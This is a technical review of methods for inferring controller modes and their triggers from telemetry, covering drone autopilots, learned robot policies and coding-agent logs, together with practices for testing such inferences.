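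All five features were internal mission variables. An outside observer with only position and speed would not know the current objective or whether the vehicle had registered an obstacle. One value of the progress variable occurred only during surveys, so that value alone was practically enough to identify a survey. The study therefore explains why the software chose a mode, and its accuracy cannot be compared with that of methods that infer the mode from motion alone.

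### How much each feature contributed

A small tree shows which conditions led to its prediction, but a neural network does not. For more complex models, Gavriilidis and colleagues proposed Shapley values, which divide the difference between a model's average output and its output for one sample among the features. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest vary as they did in past data. With $n$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

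$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(\text{features before } i,\ \text{plus } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr],$$

where the sum covers every order in which the features could be filled in.

Suppose a drone returns if its battery is low or its control link fails. In past data, the battery was low 20 percent of the time and the link was down 10 percent of the time, independently. The average probability of a return is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. Now both conditions hold, so the probability is 1. If we set the battery to its current state first, the probability rises by 0.72, and setting the link adds nothing. If we set the link first, it accounts for the whole 0.72 and the battery adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.36.

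These shares do not show whether changing one condition would have prevented the return. Neither recharging the battery nor restoring the link would have prevented it alone, because the other condition would still have triggered it.

Shapley values can also miss the source of an error. In one simulated case, the tree predicted the wrong behaviour because the progress variable had not changed, even though the survey had already begun. The tree had used this variable and two others, but the Shapley values attributed the prediction to the current objective alone.

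### State machines learned from numeric signals

A decision tree has no memory, but the same reading can have different effects in different modes. For example, a drone with 35 percent battery left stays on its route if it is following one, but keeps flying home if it is already returning. A finite-state machine can represent this because its next state depends on both the current state and the input.

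Algorithms that learn state machines need a small set of symbols as input, but telemetry consists of numbers. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to convert the numbers into symbols. Its method, MELA, first selects the inputs that best predict the system's recorded state. For each numeric input, it trains a small tree and uses its thresholds as boundaries between intervals. In a network intrusion detector, for example, it divided the number of data flows into low (below 454), medium (454 to 3,499) and high (3,500 or more).

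MELA then arranges the recorded sequences of symbols as a branching tree in which every history has its own path. The learning algorithm merges points that have the same output, as long as their recorded futures do not conflict. The result is a compact state machine whose transitions have labels such as "attack traffic, medium flow". If intervals are too wide, identical inputs can lead to different states, so MELA divides those intervals further. It discards recordings only as a last resort, and discarded 0.1 percent of them.

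Ayoughi and colleagues tested MELA on the intrusion detector and on a simulated autopilot of a De Havilland Beaver aircraft. For comparison, they divided the same inputs into intervals of equal width. Four of the 15 comparisons show how much the effect varied:

| System and input | States with MELA | States with equal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detector with three outputs, number of flows | 3 | 290 |
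| Intrusion detector with five outputs, number of flows | 47 | 410 |
| Autopilot in a climb, pitch command | 53 | 76 |
| Autopilot in a climb, throttle | 133 | 180 |

On average, MELA's machines had 49.20 percent fewer states and transitions and were 41.71 percent more accurate on new recordings. The accuracy gain was statistically significant in nine of the 15 comparisons. The paper calls the equal intervals "expertise-based", but a real expert would probably choose better boundaries, so MELA's advantage over an expert may be smaller. The autopilot machines for climbs scored 100 percent and those for descents 86.96 percent, but each figure comes from only six test flights.

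The autopilot's "states" recorded whether the aircraft had reached its target altitude within 500 seconds and how steadily it held that altitude, so they were also not flight modes. In the learned machine, for instance, a climb never succeeds if the pitch command stays low. This condition is useful, but it concerns the outcome of a flight rather than the choice of a mode. An engineer could apply the same method to a log with a recorded mode flag, though a machine with 133 states would be hard to read.

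MELA can also check a suspected rule against the learned machine. It marks rules that hold only because their condition never occurred, which is a useful warning for guards. For example, if the battery never fell below 40 percent in any flight, the log is consistent with "the drone returns below 30 percent" but contains no evidence for it.

### Estimating guards without recorded modes

Decision trees and MELA both need the mode at every moment. *Hybrid-time PINNs* (Tripathi and Raissi, 2026) estimates guards without it, but needs the equations of motion and the general form of each guard. The method uses physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to fit the measurements and satisfy known equations. It assigns one network to each stretch between mode changes and adjusts the networks, the switch times and the unknown constants together.

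The guard helps locate each switch, because an estimate that is too early would require the system to reach the guard faster than its equations allow, and one that is too late would mean the system had crossed the guard without switching. The program tries different numbers and orders of switches and stops at the smallest number that brings the total error below a set tolerance.

In the main test, a simulated robot used a spring to pull a tightly fitted pin out of a housing. The pin sticks until

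$$F - mg = \mu_s N,$$

where $F$ is the pulling force, $mg$ is the pin's weight, $N$ is the force with which the housing presses on it and $\mu_s$ is the coefficient of static friction. With $\mu_s = 0.45$ and $N = 40$ newtons, the pin starts to slip at 18.5 newtons. From noisy measurements of the spring's stretch alone, the method found all eight mode changes to within 1.1 milliseconds. Its estimate of $\mu_s$ was off by 0.1 percent, and that of the friction during slipping by 1.7 percent.

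In the same test, a model with the wrong guard still fit reasonably well. A single network with no mode changes had a total error of 18.6, not far above the tolerance of 10, but it put $\mu_s$ at 0.75. The correct sequence had an error of 4.1. The program could miss the slips because they lasted about 17 milliseconds and it checked the equations only every 23 milliseconds.

This approach could estimate the battery limit that triggers a drone's return if the engineer already knew that a battery limit was the trigger. It could not discover that the real trigger was something else. Tripathi and Raissi have not yet tested it on a physical robot. The number of sequences to try can also grow exponentially with the number of switches.

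### Rules with time limits

Some guards are easiest to write in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. ArduPilot's voltage guard could be written as

$$\square_{[0,10]}\,(V \le 10.5),$$

where $\square_{[0,10]}$ means "at every moment of a 10-second window". Signal temporal logic also measures how clearly a signal satisfies a rule. Here, this robustness is 10.5 minus the highest voltage in the window. If the voltage never exceeds 10.3 V, the robustness is 0.2. A single spike to 10.6 V makes it −0.1, and the rule fails.

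A program can learn such rules from labelled recordings, for example windows that ended in a return and windows that did not. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical guarantee. The method compares each new recording with a separate set of labelled ones and gives one label if the evidence is clear, or both if it is not. The answer includes the correct label with a probability the user chooses, such as 90 percent. On benchmark tasks, its rules made fewer errors and left fewer cases undecided than those of existing methods. The guarantee holds only if new recordings come from the same conditions as the old ones. It also applies only to the label, so a rule can meet it without containing the real trigger.

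*On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) presents a program that learns rules about the timing of events without a template. The program looks for pairs of acceptable and unacceptable recordings with the same events in the same order. In one example, a computer finishes a job after 3.5 time units in the acceptable recording and after 12.5 in the unacceptable one, so any whole-number limit from 4 to 12 separates the two. The program turns such limits into yes-or-no features, and an existing tool that ignores time then builds the full rule from them.

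A test of this method used a model of a railway gate controller with known time limits. From 750 acceptable and 750 unacceptable short recordings, the program extracted limits of 2, 3, 7 and 12, which match guards in the model, along with a limit of 17. Longer recordings often produced larger numbers, such as 36 or 62, which were sums of several delays. The best complete rule, trained on 100 recordings of each kind, correctly classified 94.48 percent of 10,000 new recordings, half of which were acceptable.

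The complete rules contained about 37 logical operators on average, too many for most people to read. With 300 or more recordings of each kind, the final search also timed out unless the program first reduced the number of features, and doing so usually lowered the accuracy. An engineer may learn more from the extracted time limits than from the finished rule.

### When the fitted condition is not the trigger

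A condition that predicts every mode change in a log may only accompany the true trigger. In a forum post titled *Crash due to battery exhaustion*, an ArduPilot user describes a test flight with the battery failsafe set to 13.5 V. He expected it to act about 10 minutes and 50 seconds into the flight. He ordered the return himself at about 11 minutes, and he reports the failsafe only at 11:37. A decision tree trained on the voltage and mode in this log would make low voltage the condition for returning, although the pilot's command caused the return.

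PX4 can also start a return because the drone has exceeded a maximum flight time, lost its control link or crossed a geofence (a virtual boundary). These conditions tend to occur late in a flight or far from home, when the battery is also low. Suppose a drone always takes off fully charged, uses 1 percent of its battery every 20 seconds and turns back after 1,400 seconds. Its battery is always at 30 percent when it turns back, so "battery at or below 30 percent" and "at least 1,400 seconds in the air" fit the log equally well.

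A decision tree that uses a variable correlated with the true trigger can mispredict what happens when the system is modified. For example, if the true trigger is flight time, a larger battery will not extend the mission, but a tree based on battery level would predict that it does. Changing a value in the tree shows only what the tree predicts, so the engineer has to change the condition in the vehicle or in a simulation of it.

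An intervention is a test in which the engineer sets one variable and keeps everything else the same. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses an intervention to study a navigation model that writes out its reasoning before it decides. The researchers replaced the reasoning with a fixed text and kept the images, instructions and model unchanged, so any change in the decision had to come from the text.

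For the drone, two simulated runs are enough to distinguish four explanations:

| Simulated conditions | Battery is the trigger | Flight time is the trigger | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery 25%, 600 s in the air | Return | Route | Return | Route |
| Battery 60%, 1,600 s in the air | Route | Return | Return | Route |

PX4 users can run this test in a web browser. The *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* uses the same code as the vehicle and shows which action follows from the chosen conditions. Users can separately set the battery warning level, low remaining flight time, a breached geofence, an exceeded flight time limit and a lost link.

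The simulation must have the same settings as the vehicle. It starts with PX4's defaults, and the maximum flight time is off by default, so an engineer who forgot to enter the real limit would wrongly rule it out as the cause of a mode change. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes* warns that some failsafes are also disabled by default when the autopilot software runs in a full flight simulation.

If there are more than a few candidate triggers, the engineer can vary them all independently over many simulated runs and train a new tree on the results. Battery level and flight time are then no longer correlated, so the tree can separate their effects. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) similarly builds trees from simulated runs, using starting conditions and control inputs as features, to find the inputs most likely to make a system violate a safety rule.

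Explaining one past flight is harder than finding a general rule, because the simulation has to reproduce the circumstances of that flight. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a robot that let an object slip would have held it with a tighter grip. The answer depends on the friction and mass in that attempt. For a drone, the engineer would have to recreate the wind and the battery's condition, then change only the suspected trigger.

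Without a simulator, the engineer needs a causal model of which conditions influence which others. Zibaei and Borth (2024) note in *Building causal models for finding actual causes of unmanned aerial vehicle failures* that methods for analysing such models exist, but building a comprehensive one is still an open problem. Experts usually do it by hand, which is slow and expensive. Zibaei and Borth instead extract cause-and-effect statements from online texts about drones and combine them into a graph. Such a graph can suggest triggers the engineer had not considered, but the texts may be wrong or describe a different autopilot.

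An engineer with a sealed autopilot and no simulator can still test the most likely triggers in flight. The engineer can launch the drone with a half-charged battery to distinguish the effect of battery level from that of flight time. The test should take place close to home, with a pilot ready to take over. If the drone turns back at 30 percent charge after only 400 seconds, flight time is not the trigger.

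## Controllers that are neural networks without a mode variable

An ordinary autopilot stores its mode as a variable, so anyone who can read its memory can check whether an inferred mode is correct. A neural network trained to fly a drone uses learned weights to turn sensor readings into commands. It may circle in some situations and fly straight home in others, but nobody programmed a mode variable into it, and its memory may contain nothing that corresponds to one.

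The "mode" of such a controller can mean either a useful summary of its behaviour or a discrete structure in the network's internal activity, which is the set of numbers its units compute as it runs. A summary, such as a segmentation of the log or a surrogate tree, is good if it predicts what the vehicle will do, and two summaries with different numbers of modes can both be good. If the mode is instead an internal structure, an analyst can look for it in the network, and a summary of behaviour can be wrong about it.

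Automata theory defines a state by behaviour alone. Two histories lead to the same state if and only if the system would then behave identically for every possible series of further inputs. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of a mode is similar. But a neural network's commands vary continuously, so two histories rarely lead to exactly the same behaviour. An engineer has to decide how similar two behaviours must be to count as the same mode, and the number of modes depends on that decision.

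### Extracting a state machine from a recurrent network

An early attempt to find discrete structure inside a controller used networks that play Atari games. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, worked with recurrent networks that have a memory of 32 numbers. At each step the network extracts features from the screen, updates its memory and chooses an action based on the memory. The method turns this into a finite-state machine in five steps:

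1. Run the trained network and record its features and memories.
2. Train two autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. One handles the features and the other the memories. Each unit in the compressed code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the original network, so that all features and memories pass through these codes. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
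4. Run the combined network again. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, each distinct feature code becomes an observation, and a table lists which state follows each pair.
5. Merge states that no series of observations can tell apart, and observations that have the same effect.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on three small tasks with four hidden modes, for which they knew the smallest correct machine. They recovered that machine exactly in 11 of 12 trials. In the remaining trial, the machine had 50 states instead of 10 but still chose the right action 98 percent of the time.

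For the Atari games nobody knew the right answer. The ranges in this table cover four sizes of code:

| Game | Score of the original network | Score of the extracted machine | States | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 or 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |
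| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |

In the three-state Pong machine, each state stands for one action, and the next state depends only on the current observation. The network therefore plays Pong without using its memory. In Bowling there is only one observation, so the network does not use the screen. It goes through a fixed series of actions and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues note that this is not obvious from watching it play.

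These states are not quite modes, because each state in this kind of machine, called a Moore machine, produces a single action, whereas one autopilot mode can produce many different commands. The Pong machine has three states but follows one rule throughout, so it is closer to a controller with a single mode.

The lower scores in Breakout come from a rare situation that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the extracted machine never does. On a vehicle, the method could miss an emergency mode that appears in one flight out of a hundred for the same reason. The last step can also hide information. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found that it can merge states with different meanings, so they start their analysis from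 the machine before merging.

### State machines from robot policies

Pan and colleagues extract a different kind of machine, in which the action depends on both the state and the current observation, so each state is closer to a mode in the sense of a control rule. Their method, ENAP, clusters a robot's observations into symbols and trains a recurrent network to summarise each history of symbols and actions. Histories with similar summaries become one state. If a test recording does not fit the machine, the method adds states until the recording fits. A second network then corrects the machine's rough action at every step.

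Pan and colleagues applied ENAP to FLOWER, a trained policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. On a fixed sequence of five subtasks, the resulting controller completed all five in 96.8 percent of attempts, compared with 90.6 percent for FLOWER. On a harder sequence, the figures were 28.2 and 15.9 percent.

Pan and colleagues achieved their aim of building a better controller, but the improvement is a problem for someone who wants to know FLOWER's modes. A controller that succeeds where FLOWER fails does not behave like FLOWER, so the state machine may describe how the task is organised better than it describes the original network.

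### Comparing task phases with internal activity

An alternative to extracting a machine is to divide a robot's behaviour into phases and check whether its internal activity divides the same way. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for MolmoBot, which also controls a robot arm from images and instructions. The researchers recorded 530 simulated attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, and labelled each moment as reach, grasp, transport or place. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to identify the phase from the activity of one layer in the part of the network that generates movements. In houses it had not been trained on, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 92 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

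This could mean that MolmoBot stores the current phase, much as an autopilot stores its mode. To test this, the researchers froze the arm for several actions. During a reach, the pause shifted the probe's prediction towards "grasp", and the share of steps in which the policy commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. That share fell by 68 points during placing and did not change during transport.

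If MolmoBot stored its phase, the phase should have survived the pause. But MolmoBot receives no record of its earlier actions, so it has to infer the phase again from the camera images. The researchers suggest that the arm stood still in the training demonstrations when the gripper opened or closed, and that the policy therefore responds to a motionless arm by operating the gripper. The probe would have scored 92 percent whether MolmoBot stored the phase or inferred it from the images.

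The researchers also decoded the four phases in two other policies, using recordings of real robots. However, the labels for these recordings came only from how far the gripper was open, so the probe may have needed little information beyond that.

Many of these policies produce several actions at a time from a single set of inputs, which complicates segmentation. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) points out that a change point can fall in the middle of such a batch, where nobody can change the input for that action alone to test what caused the change. Segment boundaries should therefore fall when the policy receives new input.

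### A driving network and its route instruction

A network's internal activity can also be grouped without the labels that a probe needs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a network that plans a car's path for the next five seconds from a front camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). They represented the network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and grouped the features that tended to be active together.

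Of the four groups that emerged, one matched left turns, one matched right turns, and the other two matched slow and fast driving straight ahead. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction 98.3 percent of the time.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because most of the scenes were straight driving. The accuracy was 99.8 percent for straight driving, 92.9 percent for left turns and 86.4 percent for right turns, which together imply that between 78 and 89 percent of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often. More importantly, the network received the route instruction as an input, along with the recent motion, from which speed can be calculated. The groups show that the network keeps this information separate internally, but not that it developed modes of its own.

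Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the planned path. They edited images to add a stop sign or a pedestrian or to turn a green light red, noted which features responded, and then amplified those features directly. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The network only planned paths for recorded scenes, so the effect on actual driving is unknown.

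### Choices made by random noise

Some robot policies start from random noise and refine it step by step into a movement, so part of such a controller's "mode" may be the noise it starts from. *MOSS* (2026) examined a policy of this kind on a navigation task with four possible routes to the goal. Of 1,000 runs, 939 succeeded, and in those the policy took the first route 20 percent of the time and the fourth 26 percent. When the researchers centred the starting noise on the average for the first route, the policy took that route in 62 percent of runs, and when they did the same for the fourth route, it took that one in 56 percent.

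No method can predict this choice from position data alone before the robot turns. Logging the starting noise would make the choice partly predictable and let an engineer reproduce it later.

Some policies output text that resembles a recorded mode flag. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes one that states its current subtask in words before it moves. But most of the information about past events that the policy uses for control is in the internal activity behind those words, so identical descriptions can lead to different movements.

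### Phases in the logs of language-model agents

A language model that works as an agent runs inside a harness, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines as the software layer that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and feedback. The harness can record telemetry on every tool call, file edit, test result and time stamp. This log does not include the model's internal activity.

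For a coding agent, simple rules can divide such a log into phases. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) uses a small state machine that labels everything before the first edit as orientation, edits as implementation, test runs as validation, edits after a failed test as debugging, and the closing steps as finalisation. As with a drone, a single action is often not enough to identify the phase, because the same edit can be implementation or debugging depending on what came before it.

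Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models on four sets of programming and command-line tasks. A language model labelled the tool calls, for example as exploring, locating the problem, implementing or verifying. The researchers also measured how far the code was from a correct solution at each moment:

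$$D(t) = 1 - \frac{\text{parts of the correct fix present at time } t}{\text{all parts of the correct fix}}.$$

Backtracking is the amount by which $D$ exceeds its lowest value so far. If an agent has written 6 of the 10 lines in a fix, $D$ is 0.4. If it then deletes 3 of them, $D$ rises to 0.7 and the backtracking is 0.3.

Agents with the same success rate can work differently, and a log that contained only "passed" or "failed" would not show the differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of tasks on SWE-Bench-Verified, but average backtracking peaked at 0.014 for Opus and 0.047 for Gemini. Opus also relied increasingly on the project's existing tests in the second half of a run, while Gemini wrote its own tests throughout and turned to the existing ones only near the end. On another benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 had equal success rates, but GPT-5.6 Sol was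 halfway to the solution after 41 percent of a typical run and Grok after 69 percent.

Gupta and colleagues could measure the code's distance only from a limited set of verified solutions, so an agent working towards a different correct solution would seem to make little progress.

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for runs that succeeded through a poor process, which can't be distinguished from other successes in outcome logs. They scored 1,136 successful runs by eight models, partly by comparing each run with other successful runs on the same task. They classified 10.7 percent as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent repeatedly broke and repaired the code, retried without new information, skipped verification or worked in a disorderly sequence. The share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across models.

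The exact percentage depends on a cutoff the researchers chose using earlier runs, and an unusual but sound approach could score badly. But the phase labels seem reliable, since seven people agreed closely on a sample of 200 steps (kappa of 0.933).

In both studies, "implementing" and "verifying" are modes in the first sense, meaning that they summarise behaviour. The researchers defined the phases before applying them, and neither study compared them with the models' internal activity. The labels can show that an agent has stopped testing its work, but not whether the model has an internal state corresponding to "verifying".

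### Why identical behaviour can hide different mechanisms

Suppose two learned controllers turn a drone around when its battery reading drops below 30 percent. The first stores the fact that it is returning and keeps flying home, while the second stores nothing and checks the reading again at every step. If the reading falls steadily in every recorded flight, the two produce identical logs. If the reading rises from 29 to 31 percent during a later flight, the first drone continues home and the second goes back to its route.

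More flights help only if they include such a recovery. A log always covers a limited set of inputs, and many controllers would produce the same outputs for those inputs but different outputs for others. This happened with MolmoBot, whose uninterrupted runs did not show whether it stored the phase or recomputed it each time.

A controller's behaviour under every possible input determines the smallest machine that could produce that behaviour, but not how the network actually produces it. A third controller could store "returning" in a hundred different internal states that all lead to the same commands, and no input could distinguish it from the first controller. The extracted Pong machines had between 373 and 383 states before merging and three or four afterwards, with no change in score.

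A difference that no input can reveal does not matter to an engineer who only wants to predict what an unmodified controller will do. But it may matter if someone retrains the network, because the same change to its weights could affect the two mechanisms differently.

A network's internal activity can reveal a difference before it shows in behaviour. In *EmboEagle* (2026), a robot has to detect when it has stalled or reached a new stage of its task, so that it can call a larger model for help. A detector that used the current camera image and the text of the subtask scored 0.925, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that used the change in the network's internal activity over the last few actions in place of the image scored 0.980. Part of this gain may come from including change over time, because no detector in the comparison received a series of images or the arm's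 recorded motion.

An engineer with access to a network's internal activity can also test whether the network uses the information a probe finds. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a probe that identified, with 71.9 percent accuracy, which of four tasks a robot policy was carrying out. The researchers then replaced the part of the activity that distinguished the tasks with the corresponding activity from a different task. The robot's movements continued undisturbed, and the experiment did not establish that this activity controls which goal the robot pursues.

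Edits to MolmoBot had clearer effects. Changing the activity that represents the gripper command made the gripper open or close accordingly, but changing the activity that represents the wrist's angle made the wrist turn in the direction opposite to the edit, as if the policy were correcting an error in its position. An engineer who finds "returning home" in a drone's network would need the same kind of test, because that activity could be the command to return or an estimate that the drone is already on its way.

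An engineer who can control the inputs can run part of this test without internal access. Freezing MolmoBot's arm changed its gripper commands, which are visible from outside. For the drone, the engineer could feed each controller a battery reading that drops to 29 percent and then recovers, and see whether the drone keeps flying home.

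## Testing the result and detecting faults or unknown modes

Anyone who infers a vehicle's mode from telemetry needs to know how often the inference is wrong, for ordinary autopilots and neural networks alike. The cheapest tests use existing recordings, so it makes sense to run them before paying for new flights.

### Splitting the data by flight

Samples from one flight share the same wind, compass error and payload, so they resemble each other in ways unrelated to the mode. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise the flight instead of the mode.

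Suppose an engineer has ten flights of the example drone, each in a steady wind, with five in heading hold and five in track hold. Nobody can distinguish these modes in a steady wind without knowing the commands, so a valid test should give about 50 percent accuracy. But the engineer pools all the samples, trains on a random 80 percent of them, and tests on the rest. One of the heading-hold flights has a heading of about 87 degrees and a track of about 76, and no other flight has this combination. For a test sample from this flight, there is a 96 percent chance that the training set contains at least one of the samples 0.2 seconds before and after it. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training sample will therefore be right almost every time in this test, but would do no better than chance on an eleventh flight.

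Putting samples from the same flight in both the training and test sets can inflate accuracy, so all samples from a flight should go in the same set. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured the effect with artificial recordings of two classes. Each segment had 20 features. Only one depended on the class, which limited the best possible accuracy to about 65 percent, and the other 19 had offsets that identified the recording. A random forest scored 99.5 percent when segments of the same recording were in both sets, and 51.5 percent when whole recordings were held out. On real radio signals from two drone models, the same change lowered F1 from 0.74 to 0.46, which is about chance level. The amount of inflation may differ for flight telemetry, but the mechanism is the same.

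More flights also make the result more precise. In Shulman's artificial data, the 95 percent interval around the accuracy on held-out recordings was ±13 percentage points with two recordings per class and ±3 points with 32. Cutting each recording into more segments does not make up for having too few recordings.

*AeroTSBoost* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained boosted decision trees on 1,389 real flight logs from PX4 drones to detect errors in the drones' estimates of their own position and motion. It compared three ways of splitting the telemetry. The score in this table is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of anomalous windows, which was 0.11 in the first test set.

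| Training and test data | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later parts of the same logs | 0.75 |
| The same, with a gap of at least 10.8 seconds between the parts | 0.61 |
| Different logs | 0.64 |

Leakage between neighbouring windows probably explains only part of the drop to 0.61, because the gap also removed about two thirds of the anomalous test windows, which changed how difficult the test was.

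The engineer has to make every choice, including alarm thresholds, without using the test data. Wei and colleagues used the test labels to choose the thresholds for their F1 scores, and they describe those scores as upper bounds.

### Simple baselines and errors for each mode

The next step is to compare the method with simpler ones, such as always predicting the most common mode, a few hand-written rules, and decision trees on basic statistics. On held-out logs, the full method of Wei and colleagues, with 18 statistics per signal, scored 0.639. A version with only basic statistics, such as the mean and spread, scored 0.629. Scores varied by about 0.03 between runs, so the extra statistics made no clear difference. Four detectors with more elaborate designs scored between 0.18 and 0.22, but they did not use the anomaly labels in training, so their lower scores do not show that neural networks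 are worse at the task.

A method can score well overall while almost never recognising one of the modes. A confusion matrix, a table with the true modes as rows and the inferred modes as columns, shows how often the method mistakes each mode for each of the others. The table should also give the number of separate episodes of each mode, because 500 samples from one landing only show how the method performs on that landing.

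On held-out logs, Wei and colleagues' detector scored 0.66 for errors in position data from external sources such as cameras, but only 0.10 for altitude errors. Rarer errors tend to get lower scores on this measure, which explains part of the gap. For errors in satellite position, the detector scored 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The standard deviation is large because each test set contained only about ten such events, which is too few to tell a useful detector from a poor one.

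### Delay and false alarms

A live observer also needs to know how long the method takes to detect a change. Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019), whose *ALFA* dataset contains real flights with deliberate faults, recommend reporting both the average and the maximum delay, because one slow detection can be enough to lose an aircraft. The engineer should count missed changes separately. Otherwise, a method that detects only the easy changes will appear fast.

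Measuring detection delay requires labels with accurate start times. ALFA's labels start at most 0.2 seconds after the fault. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) provides the logs that Wei and colleagues used, but its labels mark approximate regions and are not meant to give exact start times. A test on these logs can show whether a detector flagged an event, but not whether it took one second or three to do so.

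False alarms are easier to judge per hour than as a percentage. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) set the alarm threshold so that fewer than one normal window in 1,000 would trigger it. For a drone monitor that checks two windows a second, this limit would allow about seven false alarms an hour. The paper's detector separated normal from anomalous data almost perfectly, but the anomalies were artificial disturbances added to real telemetry, and real faults may be harder to detect.

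Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, so a method is hard to judge from its delay at a single false-alarm rate. Reporting the delay at several rates, such as one false alarm an hour and one every ten hours, is better.

### Calibration

A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the segments that it labels with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent should be correct. To check this, the engineer groups the answers by stated probability and compares each group's average probability $p_b$ with the share of correct answers $a_b$. The expected calibration error averages the differences:

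$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert a_b - p_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total.

Suppose a method labels 200 segments from held-out flights. It assigns an average probability of 0.95 to 100 of its labels, of which 80 are correct, and 0.60 to the other 100, of which 60 are correct. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.075, all of it from overconfidence in the first group. An engineer could correct this by reporting 0.80 instead of 0.95, and then test the correction on other flights. Each segment should count once, because the labels for its hundreds of samples tend to be right or wrong together.

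Classifier scores often look like probabilities but are not calibrated. Wei and colleagues treat their scores only as a ranking. Anomalies made up 5.9 percent of their training windows, and they weighted these windows to have the same total influence as the normal ones. If a classifier fitted such weighted data perfectly, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a 5.9 percent probability of an anomaly, and a score of 0.9 to a 36 percent probability.

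### Other vehicles and other weather

Held-out flights usually come from the same vehicle and the same few weeks as the training flights. A harder test is to hold out all the windy days or all the flights of one aircraft. The drone in the running example circles at 14.3 degrees a second, but a larger one flying at the same speed on a 200 m radius turns at 5.7 degrees a second. A classifier that has learned the first turn rate may not recognise the second as circling.

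Wei and colleagues also tested their method on ALFA's fixed-wing aircraft, where it scored 0.93 after they retrained the classifier on ALFA flights. The result shows that the method works on another vehicle, but not that a classifier trained on one vehicle works on another. An engineer who plans to use a trained classifier on a new vehicle has to test it on that vehicle without retraining.

### Why a fixed list always gives an answer

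A method can pass all these tests and still fail when the vehicle enters a mode that is not on the method's list. A bank of filters usually selects the most probable mode on its list, as in *Simultaneous Mode, Input and State Estimation for Switched Linear Stochastic Systems* (2016). The probabilities always add up to 1, so some mode ranks highest even if none fits. The same is true of most classifiers.

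Suppose each report contains two signals, and two filters predict it. For mode $j$, let $r_j$ be the vector of the two residuals and $S_j$ their covariance matrix, which plays the role of the variance when there are several signals. The squared normalised residual is

$$d_j^2 = r_j^{\mathsf T} S_j^{-1} r_j.$$

For a single signal, this is the residual in standard deviations, squared. Suppose the two filters give $d_1^2 = 14$ and $d_2^2 = 20$. If the modes were equally probable before the report and their covariances are equal, the probability of the first mode is

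$$\frac{e^{-14/2}}{e^{-14/2} + e^{-20/2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3}} = 0.95.$$

Neither model fits the data, although the first mode seems almost certain because its model fits better than the second. If a mode is the true one and its filter has the right noise settings, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Its average is then 2, and the probability that it exceeds a value $c$ is $e^{-c/2}$. Only one report in 1,000 should give a $d^2$ above 13.8, but $d^2$ is above 13.8 for both filters.

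A method that can answer "unknown" needs a test of fit before the comparison:

1. Reject every mode whose $d_j^2$ exceeds the limit.
2. If no mode remains, answer "unknown".
3. Otherwise, calculate the probabilities of the remaining modes. Name the most probable one if it passes a threshold such as 0.9, or list the candidates if none does.

*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) uses a similar test for faults missing from the list. When every model fails, the method resets all the probabilities to equal values and continues rather than immediately concluding that the true fault is missing, because noise can cause the true model to fail by chance. In the running example, a limit of 13.8 would reject the true mode about once every 200 seconds.

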